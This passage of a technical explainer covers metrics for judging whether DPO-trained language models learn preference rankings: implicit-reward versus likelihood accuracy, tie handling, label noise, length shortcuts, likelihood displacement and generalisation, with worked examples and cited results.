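| A | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | −0.3 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | −0.1 | 4 | 1 |

Five responses make ten pairs. The implicit reward has A and B the wrong way round, and also D and E, but it orders the other eight pairs correctly. Let $C$ be the number of pairs it orders correctly, $D$ the number it orders wrongly and $T$ the number to which it gives equal rewards. Implicit-reward accuracy, with half credit for ties, is then

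$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{C + D + T} = \frac{8}{10} = 0.80.$$

Kendall's tau subtracts the wrong pairs from the right ones:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D + T} = \frac{8 - 2}{10} = 0.60.$$

Kendall's tau runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows that, without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the two give the same information. Counting each tied pair as half correct preserves this relation when the implicit reward has ties. If A and B had equal implicit rewards, accuracy would be 0.85 and tau 0.70.

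Spearman's correlation uses the rank differences $d_i$ of the $n$ responses:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.80.$$

Spearman's correlation squares the differences in rank, so it penalizes one large displacement more than several small ones. The order B, C, A, D, E also has two wrong pairs, so its accuracy and tau are the same as before, but A has fallen two places and Spearman's correlation drops to 0.70.

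Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts on which the response with the highest implicit reward is also the best by the known ranking. It matches the common practice of drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. The example fails this test because B has the highest implicit reward. If the two errors had instead been swaps of B with C and D with E, the example would have passed with the same pairwise accuracy, tau and Spearman's correlation. Guessing is right 1 time in N on average. Malik and colleagues use four responses, so their chance level is 25 per cent, which leaves more room between a weak scorer and a guess than the 50 per cent of a pairwise test.

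All four measures ignore the size of the reward differences, so it helps to break accuracy down by the gap in the known reward. Krack and colleagues did this and found that more than 80 per cent of pairs were in the right order when the gap was between 0.06 and 0.7 on a normalised scale. Accuracy fell at larger gaps, which they attribute to moments such as an object slipping from the gripper, when two nearly identical images have very different rewards.

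The rule for scoring ties needs stating because it can decide the result. *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) counts a pair as right only if the better response scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as wrong. Under that rule, a video reward model called LiFT scored 19.5 per cent in Li and colleagues' tests, far below chance. It gave both videos the same score in 61 per cent of pairs, and was right on 50.7 per cent of the rest. Counting each tie as half right gives about 50 per cent, a fair score for a model that can't tell the videos apart. Implicit rewards rarely tie exactly unless they are rounded.

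The known ranking can have ties too. Dropping the tied pairs is simplest, but Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) point out in *Ties Matter* that this loses information. In their machine translation data, experts gave equal scores to as many as 53 per cent of the pairs of translations for one language pair. If six translations have known scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, a scorer that outputs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 looks perfect once the tied pairs are dropped, even though it gives different scores to four equal translations. Deutsch and colleagues prefer to give credit for predicting ties, which for a continuous score means choosing a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie.

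Malik and colleagues take another approach to questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. They check whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

### Comparing only within a prompt

Pooling prompts makes even an optimal policy score badly, because implicit rewards aren't comparable across prompts. In the earlier example of two prompts, with true rewards of 0 to 3 and 10 to 13, the eight responses make 28 pairs. The optimal policy orders all 12 pairs within a prompt correctly. Of the 16 pairs that cross prompts, it orders 6 correctly and 6 incorrectly, and ties 4. If ties count as half correct, its accuracy is 71 per cent.

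The remedy is to compute the measure separately for each prompt and average the results, which Deutsch and colleagues call grouping by item. Averaging also stops a few prompts from dominating, since a prompt with ten responses would contribute 45 pairs to a pooled score, while a prompt with two would contribute one. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) applies a similar restriction outside language, computing Kendall's tau between a learned reward and the true one over 500 simulated episodes that all begin from the same state.

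### Sampling error and wrong labels

For $n$ independent pairs and a measured accuracy of $p$, the 95 per cent interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy of 65 per cent, the interval runs from 62 to 68 per cent. Halving its width takes four times as many pairs.

Pairs from one prompt are not independent. A hundred prompts with five responses each make 1,000 pairs, but a policy that misunderstands one prompt may get most of its ten pairs wrong. In the extreme case, where each prompt's ten pairs are either all right or all wrong, the interval is 9 points either way. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts, with all their responses, accounts for this dependence. To compare two policies, one should score both on the same pairs and resample the difference, because much of the random variation from the choice of pairs then cancels.

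Wrong labels lower the score of a good policy. Suppose the implicit reward orders 90 per cent of pairs correctly, the labels are right 80 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

A perfect scorer would get only 80 per cent. More generally, if the labels are right with probability $q$ and the measured accuracy is $m$, the true accuracy is

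$$a = \frac{m - (1-q)}{2q - 1}.$$

With a measured agreement of 0.74 and $q = 0.8$, the correction recovers 0.9. It also increases the sampling error from 2.7 points to 4.5 and requires an estimate of $q$, which could come from experts relabeling a sample.

The formula's weakest assumption is that the policy's errors are independent of the annotators' errors. If the annotators make mistakes because they prefer long answers, and the policy learned the same preference from similar annotators, their errors coincide. In the worst case, the policy reproduces every mistake and scores 100 per cent agreement while being right on only 80 per cent. The formula would then give an accuracy of 133 per cent, which is impossible and so reveals the problem. Milder overlap gives an estimate that is too high but still plausible.

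### Controls

A model could reach 65 per cent accuracy because it learned the right preference, because it learned something correlated with that preference, or because of a bug. Four controls help to distinguish these causes.

The test prompts should not appear in the preference training data, so the data should be split by prompt rather than by pair. Li and colleagues split this way because several of their pairs reuse the same original video, and splitting by pair would put that video in both the training and test sets.

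A *length-only scorer* ranks the longer response higher every time. If its agreement with the known ranking is 63 per cent and the policy's is 65, length could account for nearly all of the policy's agreement. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) balanced three preference datasets by length and trained explicit reward models on them. Accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent on one dataset, from 70 to 61.9 on another and from 80 to 73.1 on the third.

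Which model wrote a response can be a shortcut too, just as length can. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, studied a benchmark in which judges choose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in a video. They trained a simple classifier given only the lengths of the descriptions and which models had written them. It scored 65.8 on weighted F1, a measure close to accuracy, while 7-billion-parameter judges fine-tuned for the task scored between 66.5 and 67.2 when they answered without written reasoning. The classifier still scored 64.4 on pairs of similar length, so matching lengths would not have exposed the problem. If the responses come from several models, a scorer given only the model's name is worth running alongside the length-only one.

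The most informative pairs are those where the shortcut favors the wrong answer. When the human label went against the writers' usual win rates, Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned judges scored between 20 and 42, well below chance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) builds such a test for length, using correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems at different levels of verbosity. It sensibly allows length to affect the reward, as long as verbosity alone doesn't lift a wrong answer above a right one.

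Scorers that need little compute can also reveal a badly built label before anyone tests a policy. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), one label counted a public comment on a regulation as successful if any matched agency response reported a change. Comments with more matched responses therefore had more chances to succeed. The number of matched responses alone scored 0.695 against this label and 0.589 against the majority-vote label that replaced it.

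Randomly swapping which response in each pair counts as better should bring accuracy to about 50 per cent. With 1,000 independent pairs, it should fall between 47 and 53 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. Repeated results outside that range suggest a bug in the code. Shuffling does not reveal a length shortcut, because it removes every link between the responses and the labels, including length. A version that takes more compute is to train a new policy on shuffled preference pairs and score it against the true known ranking. Any consistent agreement then comes from something other than the training labels.

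The untrained policy's implicit rewards are all zero, so it should score 50 per cent with half credit for ties. It scores 0 if ties count as wrong, and 100 if the comparison uses "greater than or equal to", which counts them as correct. Best-of-N code can have a similar bug, because many programs break ties for the highest score by returning the first item. If the best response always comes first in the file, the untrained policy then gets every prompt right.

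Tau-b, the standard software version of Kendall's tau, is undefined when all the scores are equal. Deutsch and colleagues warn that evaluation code in practice leaves such groups out of the average. When they rounded one translation metric's scores into a few bins, its average correlation rose sharply because the scores in the difficult groups all became tied and those groups were dropped. Counting the prompts included in the average reveals this problem.

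### How many responses per prompt

Most preference datasets have two responses per prompt. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether having more responses would make accuracy a better guide to policy regret, the performance lost by optimising a policy for an imperfect reward instead of the true one. They trained ten explicit reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as imperfect rewards, which gave 90 combinations. They estimated regret by dividing the policy's gain in gold reward after optimising for the imperfect model by its gain after optimising for the gold model.

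Accuracy on RewardBench's pairs predicted this ratio moderately well. Spearman's correlation was 0.75 when the policy picked the best of 1,280 responses, and 0.61 when it trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Wen and colleagues then sampled new responses and compared tests with two and five per prompt:

| Test | Best-of-N, correlation | PPO, correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
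| Accuracy, five responses | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Kendall's tau, five responses | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Spearman's correlation, five responses | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 |

The average correlation rises only slightly with five responses, but its spread over repeated samples of responses falls by more than half. The choice among accuracy, tau and Spearman's correlation hardly matters.

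Collecting five responses per prompt instead of two increases the total number of responses, so Wen and colleagues also compared test sets with the same total. More responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. They then fixed the number of comparisons that simulated, error-prone annotators could make. Extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-N, with quickly diminishing returns on a small budget, but gave no significant advantage for PPO. Four or five responses per prompt therefore make sense when a program or gold model can rank them almost for free, but the case is weaker with paid annotators.

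The choice of responses to compare also matters. Tests that compared middling responses with poor ones best predicted regret for best-of-N, while tests that compared good responses with middling ones best predicted it for PPO. All these results concern explicit reward models that differ mainly in random label noise. When the models differed in their training data instead, the link between accuracy and regret was much weaker than when they differed in size. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also found weak links between benchmark rankings and later performance, with Spearman correlations of at most 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO.

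### Testing the order under small edits

A policy can rank clean pairs correctly and still be fragile. Zang and colleagues built the Reward Auditor to detect this by editing pairs in ways that shouldn't change which response is better. Besides the prompt edits described earlier, it applies five edits to responses: lengthening them, adding Markdown structure, replacing key words with synonyms, translating them, and combining translation with Markdown and extra length.

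For each pair, they convert the reward margin into a Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins, before and after the edit. This registers a fall from 90 to 60 per cent, which accuracy would miss because the better response still ranks first. They then randomly flip the sign of each pair's change, many times, to see how often chance produces a drop as large as the real one. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so a small, consistent drop can have the same effect size as a large, erratic one. Testing ten edits on each model would produce some false alarms, so they adjust the significance thresholds to limit these.

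On the chat pairs of RM-Bench, 22 of the 26 reward models lost a significant amount of confidence under at least one edit. The paper's table shows 15 doing so under edits to both prompts and responses, although its text gives that figure as 21. Both DPO-trained models withstood the edits to prompts, but they differed sharply on the edits to responses. Tulu 2 DPO 13B had no significant loss under any of the five, while SOLAR 10.7B Instruct lost confidence under all of them, and its effect size of 0.91 for added Markdown was the largest in the table. Accuracy on the unedited pairs would not have shown how much SOLAR's ranking depends on formatting.

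The test assumes that the edit preserves the known order. Adding Markdown to both responses probably does, but replacing a word with a poorly chosen synonym can introduce an error into a correct answer. If agreement drops significantly after synonym replacement, it is worth checking a few dozen pairs by hand before attributing the drop to the policy.

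## Ranking by implicit reward and ranking by likelihood

A trained policy can be used to rank a pair of responses by comparing either their implicit rewards or how likely the policy is to produce each one. Likelihood accuracy is the share of pairs that the second method ranks correctly, and it can be low even when training has reached the exact optimum.

In the four-response example, the optimal policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.21, 0.26, 0.29 and 0.24. Ranking by implicit reward gives D, C, B, A, which matches the true rewards. Ranking by likelihood gives C, B, D, A, which gets four of the six pairs right but wrongly places D below C and B. D started with the lowest probability, and at a beta of 2 its higher reward was not enough to raise it above them. The likelihood ranking is still a large improvement on the reference model's, which had all six pairs wrong.

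For any two responses, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The sign of the left side gives the likelihood ranking, and the sign of the last term gives the implicit-reward ranking. The two rankings differ when the reference model gives the worse response a higher log-probability, by more than the reward difference divided by beta. For D against C, the right side is −0.69 + 0.50 = −0.19, so C remains more likely than D even though D has the higher implicit reward.

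Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, prove a similar result for a family of losses for training on ranked lists. If the loss weights the ranks suitably, the implicit reward preserves the true order at the optimum for any beta. Their proof covers the likelihood order only when beta is small enough for the reward to outweigh the reference model's bias. For the four responses, the same calculation gives a beta threshold of 1.44, below which likelihood orders all six pairs correctly. When beta is above 3.48, likelihood orders all six incorrectly, while the implicit reward still orders them correctly.

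### Likelihood accuracy in released models

The best-known measurements come from Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. This is a different team from the one that had DPO models label their own training data. Their "ranking accuracy" is likelihood accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the other. They distinguish it from the implicit-reward accuracy that RewardBench reports for DPO models.

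They tested openly available models, from GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter models such as Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, on up to 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets. Four of the models had been preference-trained: Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Tulu 2 DPO 7B and Zephyr 7B DPO. On most of the datasets, all four scored below 60 per cent.

Two of these models have counterparts trained only with supervised fine-tuning, so comparing each pair shows how much DPO changed. The table gives percentages for summed log-probabilities and for the average per token.

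| Dataset | Score | Tulu 2, supervised | Tulu 2, DPO | Zephyr, supervised | Zephyr, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test | Sum | 46.7 | 46.1 | 46.2 | 46.5 |
| | Average | 51.8 | 51.4 | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test | Sum | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.5 | 23.4 |
| | Average | 44.4 | 45.3 | 43.9 | 42.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, without ties | Sum | 41.9 | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| | Average | 53.2 | 53.4 | 54.5 | 54.3 |
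| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | Sum | 77.8 | 77.7 | 78.9 | 79.6 |
| | Average | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 95.1 |

No figure changes by more than 1.4 points. Ranking by summed log-likelihood scores well below 50 per cent on three datasets, probably because people tend to prefer longer responses and every extra token lowers the sum. Averaging over tokens removes most of this length effect, but Chen and colleagues doubt that the averaged score means much in practice, since nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised likelihood.

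Scores are low except on the synthetic GPT-J set, where even GPT-2 reaches 81.5 per cent by the average. No model scores above 3.5 per cent on UltraFeedback, where the policy has to put four responses in exactly the right order. A random guess would do that 4.2 per cent of the time, so these scores can't be compared with the pairwise ones.

### How high likelihood accuracy could go

Since the reference model can hold back even a perfect optimum, 100 per cent is not always the right yardstick. Chen and colleagues work out what the optimum would score. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. As before, the DPO loss is lowest when the margin matches the raters' log odds, $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. Dividing by beta and adding back the reference model's log-ratio gives their Theorem 3.1, here in its exponentiated form:

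$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If 70 per cent of raters favour $y_w$, the odds are 7 to 3, and their logarithm is 0.85. At a beta of 1, the optimum therefore ranks the pair correctly as long as the reference deficit is below 0.85 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), which means that the reference made the worse response less than 2.3 times as probable as the better one. At a beta of 0.1, the limit is 8.5 nats, or a factor of about 4,800. Whole responses can differ by more than this, because 17 extra tokens with a probability of 0.6 each lower a response's log-likelihood by 8.7 nats.

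The idealised accuracy is the share of pairs for which the right side of the formula exceeds 1. Computing it requires the raters' individual votes, which few datasets include, so Chen and colleagues used the AlpacaFarm validation set, which has four votes for each pair. They didn't know the beta of every model, so they tried values of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10.

| Model | Sum, measured | Sum, idealised (min / median / max) | Average, measured | Average, idealised (min / median / max) |
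|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42 | 90 / 99 / 100 | 54 | 86 / 98 / 100 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42 | 91 / 99 / 100 | 53 | 87 / 97 / 100 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40 | 67 / 93 / 100 | 54 | 73 / 73 / 97 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40 | 91 / 99 / 100 | 53 | 87 / 97 / 100 |

They call the distance between the measured accuracy and the idealised median the alignment gap. It runs from 19 to 59 points.

The idealised figures are probably too high. A unanimous vote would imply infinite odds, so Chen and colleagues gave the losing side a share of 0.001, which makes the odds about 1,000 to 1. But if 85 per cent of all people preferred a response, the true odds would be under 6 to 1, and four raters would all prefer it about half the time.

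The minimum for summed likelihoods is also hard to explain. It should occur at a beta of 10, where even those inflated odds can correct a ranking error of only 0.69 nats. Zephyr's supervised counterpart ranks 41.5 per cent of these pairs correctly. If that model was the reference, reaching 90 per cent would require nearly half of all the pairs to be wrong by less than 0.69 nats, and totals over whole responses usually differ by much more. This calculation affects the size of the alignment gap but not the low measured accuracies.

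### Why training rarely flips a wrong order

To see how the ranking changes during training, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. They grouped 1,000 of the training pairs by whether the reference model and the current policy ranked them correctly.

The loss fell steadily and the margins grew, but few pairs changed order. In the Pythia run that the paper describes in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly by the point of lowest validation loss. Likelihood accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. These pairs came from the training set, so poor generalisation can't explain why so few changed order.

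Their Theorem 4.1 gives the loss that a correction requires. Let $c$ be the reference model's deficit on a pair, the amount by which its log-probability for $y_l$ exceeds its log-probability for $y_w$. The policy ranks the pair correctly by likelihood exactly when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l) \le -\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

At a beta of 0.1, a pair with a deficit of 1 nat changes order once its loss falls below 0.64, slightly under the starting value of 0.69. The loss must fall below 0.36 for a deficit of 8.5 nats and below 0.007 for a deficit of 50 nats. A pair whose loss has fallen to 0.6 has changed order only if its deficit was under 2 nats. In HH-RLHF, the pairs with the largest deficits were also much longer than the easy ones.

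The same problem affects Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO whose squared loss pushes the log-ratio margin toward a fixed target. If the reference deficit is larger than that target, the likelihood order stays wrong even when the loss is zero.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is badly designed for producing high ranking accuracy. This is true when accuracy is measured by likelihood, but most of the pairs that remain misranked by likelihood are ranked correctly by implicit reward. If the better response starts 8.5 nats below the worse one in log-likelihood and training narrows the gap to 3, it has gained 5.5 nats on the worse one. That gain gives it the higher implicit reward, which is the purpose of the loss, even though its likelihood is still lower.

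Liu and colleagues measured both accuracies on held-out UltraFeedback pairs while varying beta. The last column for each model gives its AlpacaEval 2 score.

| Beta | Mistral, implicit reward | Mistral, likelihood | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu 2, implicit reward | Tulu 2, likelihood | Tulu 2, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0 | 43.5 | 7.57 | 50.0 | 43.9 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 14.03 | 77.3 | 46.2 | 9.38 |
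| 0.05 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 13.29 | 77.8 | 48.3 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 16.06 | 76.6 | 53.6 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 16.25 | 75.8 | 60.5 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 12.36 | 75.0 | 68.0 | degenerate |

The theory predicts this pattern. Reducing beta from 0.1 to 0.005 raises likelihood accuracy by more than 20 points in both models but changes implicit-reward accuracy by less than 5. Likelihood accuracy is highest in a Mistral model whose performance has fallen from its peak and a Tulu 2 model that no longer works.

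### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The chosen responses can lose probability while the margin grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case in which GPT-2 Medium was trained on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF for 1,000 epochs. The average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the chosen responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones, so the gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6 nats. The chosen responses were more likely on average at both the start and end of training, so likelihood accuracy could look good throughout.

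When training lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, other responses become more likely. Suppose training on a single pair from the four-response example, D over C, moves the probabilities of A, B, C and D from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.54, 0.40, 0.01 and 0.05. At a beta of 2, the pair now has a large margin of 4.6, and D beats C by both implicit reward and likelihood. But the policy gives one of the two worst answers 94 per cent of the time, and its average true reward has dropped from 1 to 0.57. Scoring all four responses reveals the problem, because the implicit reward ranks only one of the six pairs correctly.

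Razin and colleagues produced this kind of failure by running DPO on a single prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. They first fine-tuned each model briefly on the preferred tokens. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". They call the first kind of displacement catastrophic and the second benign.

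Their explanation starts from the model's last layer, where every token has a vector. A training step on a single-token pair moves the model's internal state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share, including their negative meaning. The internal state then moves in the direction that remains, and any token whose vector points that way gains probability.

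For longer responses, they measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H(y)$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions of response $y$, the score is

$$\text{CHES}(y_w,y_l) = \langle H(y_w), H(y_l)\rangle - \lVert H(y_w)\rVert^2.$$

Models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with a different score for each group. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

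In their main experiment, on safety training, they gave Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and drew two responses to each prompt. They ranked refusals, as identified by a judge model, above compliance and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the loss, but it also cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma. Refusal rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. These drops occurred even though no pair ranked compliance above refusal.

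Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did. Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is always harmful, and they note that DPO has improved many models in which displacement presumably occurred.

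Some decline is even to be expected. If the chosen responses resemble the reference model's own output, their average log-ratio is close to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big),$$

which is negative for any policy that has moved at all. For the exact optimum in the four-response example, it is −0.13. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), Rafailov and colleagues predicted the fall in chosen log-probability from their token-level theory of DPO.

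In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63 per cent of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. The paper's own loss, which pulls a response back towards the reference more strongly once it has lost probability, reduced this to 4.21 per cent. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports that a supervised term largely suppressed the decline in probability in its runs, though it includes no run without the term for comparison. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) stresses that the DPO loss itself doesn't determine which responses gain the lost probability.

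### Which ranking to measure

Chen and colleagues choose likelihood because people sample from the policy, not from the ratio between two models. An implicit reward that ranks D first does little for a user if the policy usually gives another answer. *SimPO* bases its training method on a similar argument. It finds that, on the UltraFeedback training set, average log-likelihood misranks almost half of the pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranks correctly. That average matters directly in beam search, which keeps the most probable partial responses during generation, and in multiple-choice tests that pick the most probable option.

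The argument for using the implicit reward is that it is the only thing DPO fits. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes DPO as finding the policy whose induced reward best explains the observed preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, makes the same point and adds that people often misunderstand it. On this view, a low likelihood accuracy may only reflect the reference model's tendencies, which the preference labels don't describe and the divergence penalty is meant to preserve.

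Likelihood accuracy is also less closely connected to sampling than it seems. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 90 per cent of the time, spread evenly over 900 wordings, and gives one fixed wrong answer the other 10 per cent. Each correct wording has a probability of only 0.1 per cent, so the wrong answer is more likely than any of them and the policy's likelihood accuracy is zero. Free-form text has this structure to some degree, since a good answer can usually be worded in many ways.

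Evidence on output quality supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues tracked a Pythia 2.8B model during DPO and had GPT-4 compare its answers to 500 training prompts with the reference model's. The win rate and likelihood accuracy both rose at first. As the weights moved further from their starting point, likelihood accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. The researchers then trained models with the reference term in the loss multiplied by factors from 0 to 2. With factors of 1.25 or more, which kept the policy closer to its reference, the two measures moved together. They suspect that increasing the margin too much damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

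*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports a compatible result with larger models. The researchers trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each method, and used a reward model to compare the outputs with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other systems. Neither a higher likelihood for the better responses nor a wider likelihood gap between better and worse responses reliably improved the win probability, and very wide gaps often went with worse results. A slightly lower likelihood tended to make outputs more varied and to help on new prompts. The researchers propose two signs that likelihood has fallen too far: the ten most probable next tokens hold a shrinking share of the total probability, or the spread of probability among those ten narrows.

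These results are evidence against using likelihood accuracy as a measure of quality, which Chen and colleagues don't recommend either. They don't show that implicit-reward accuracy would do better. In the table from Liu and colleagues, the Mistral model with the highest implicit-reward accuracy has the lowest AlpacaEval 2 score of the five trained models. The implicit reward is the right score for checking whether a policy learned a known ranking, because it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Finding out what the policy will write requires sampling from it. Reporting the average log-probability of the better responses before and after training requires no extra computation, since the two models' total log-probabilities are already available, and it reveals displacement that both accuracies can miss.

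Researchers still use likelihood to judge new training methods. Haldar and colleagues had five models answer each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked the answers with a reward model and compared that ranking with the policy's average log-likelihoods. Across three models, ordinary DPO raised Spearman's correlation by 0.009 to 0.085. Their best variant raised the correlation for Qwen2.5 0.5B from 0.03 to 0.16 and its pairwise accuracy from 51.6 to 56.7 per cent. These gains are small for methods whose implicit reward should, at the optimum, reproduce the ranking exactly. The reported ranking results use likelihood, so they do not measure how closely the implicit reward matched the reward model's ranking.

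## Testing the ranking on responses the model was not trained on

DPO fits the implicit reward to the responses in its preference pairs, but people mostly use the reward to score other responses. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs is the natural comparison, because it can use the same loss and starting model and differ only in how it computes the score. If both fail on new responses, the data may be the cause. If only the implicit reward fails, the cause is probably the use of probability ratios as scores.

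### Moving to other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model with DPO and, separately, as an explicit reward model, on Chatbot Arena conversations, HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. They tested each trained model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets. These figures are percentages averaged over the three models.

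| Training data | Own test set, implicit | Own test set, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |
| Average | 76.7 | 76.6 | 63.5 | 66.3 |

The implicit and explicit rewards were equally accurate on their own test sets, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52 per cent of experiments. On other datasets, it was more accurate in more than 90 per cent. Lin and colleagues report a mean drop of 3 per cent and a maximum drop of 7 per cent for the implicit reward, which are the percentage-point gaps between it and the explicit model. Both lost much more accuracy than this when moved to new data. The explicit models lost about 10 points and the implicit rewards about 13, so most of the decline does not depend on how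 the reward is computed.

With Gemma 2B, the implicit reward still outperformed the explicit model in 4 of the 15 transfers to another dataset. It scored one point higher when both were trained on Chatbot Arena and tested on Nectar, another chat dataset, but 5 points lower when both were trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Nectar.

A new dataset changes the prompts, the responses and often the annotators at once. Lin and colleagues therefore ran two narrower tests with Gemma 2B. In one, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same people labelling both. In the other, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward model in both tests.

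They also measured how much this hurts the policy when the reward labels new training data. A first round of DPO on UltraFeedback had raised Gemma 2B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 5.88 to 10.09 per cent. They then used each kind of reward to label the policy's own responses to new prompts, much as in the bootstrapping experiments described earlier. After two such rounds, the win rate was 13.86 per cent with labels from the explicit model and 11.13 per cent with labels from the implicit reward.

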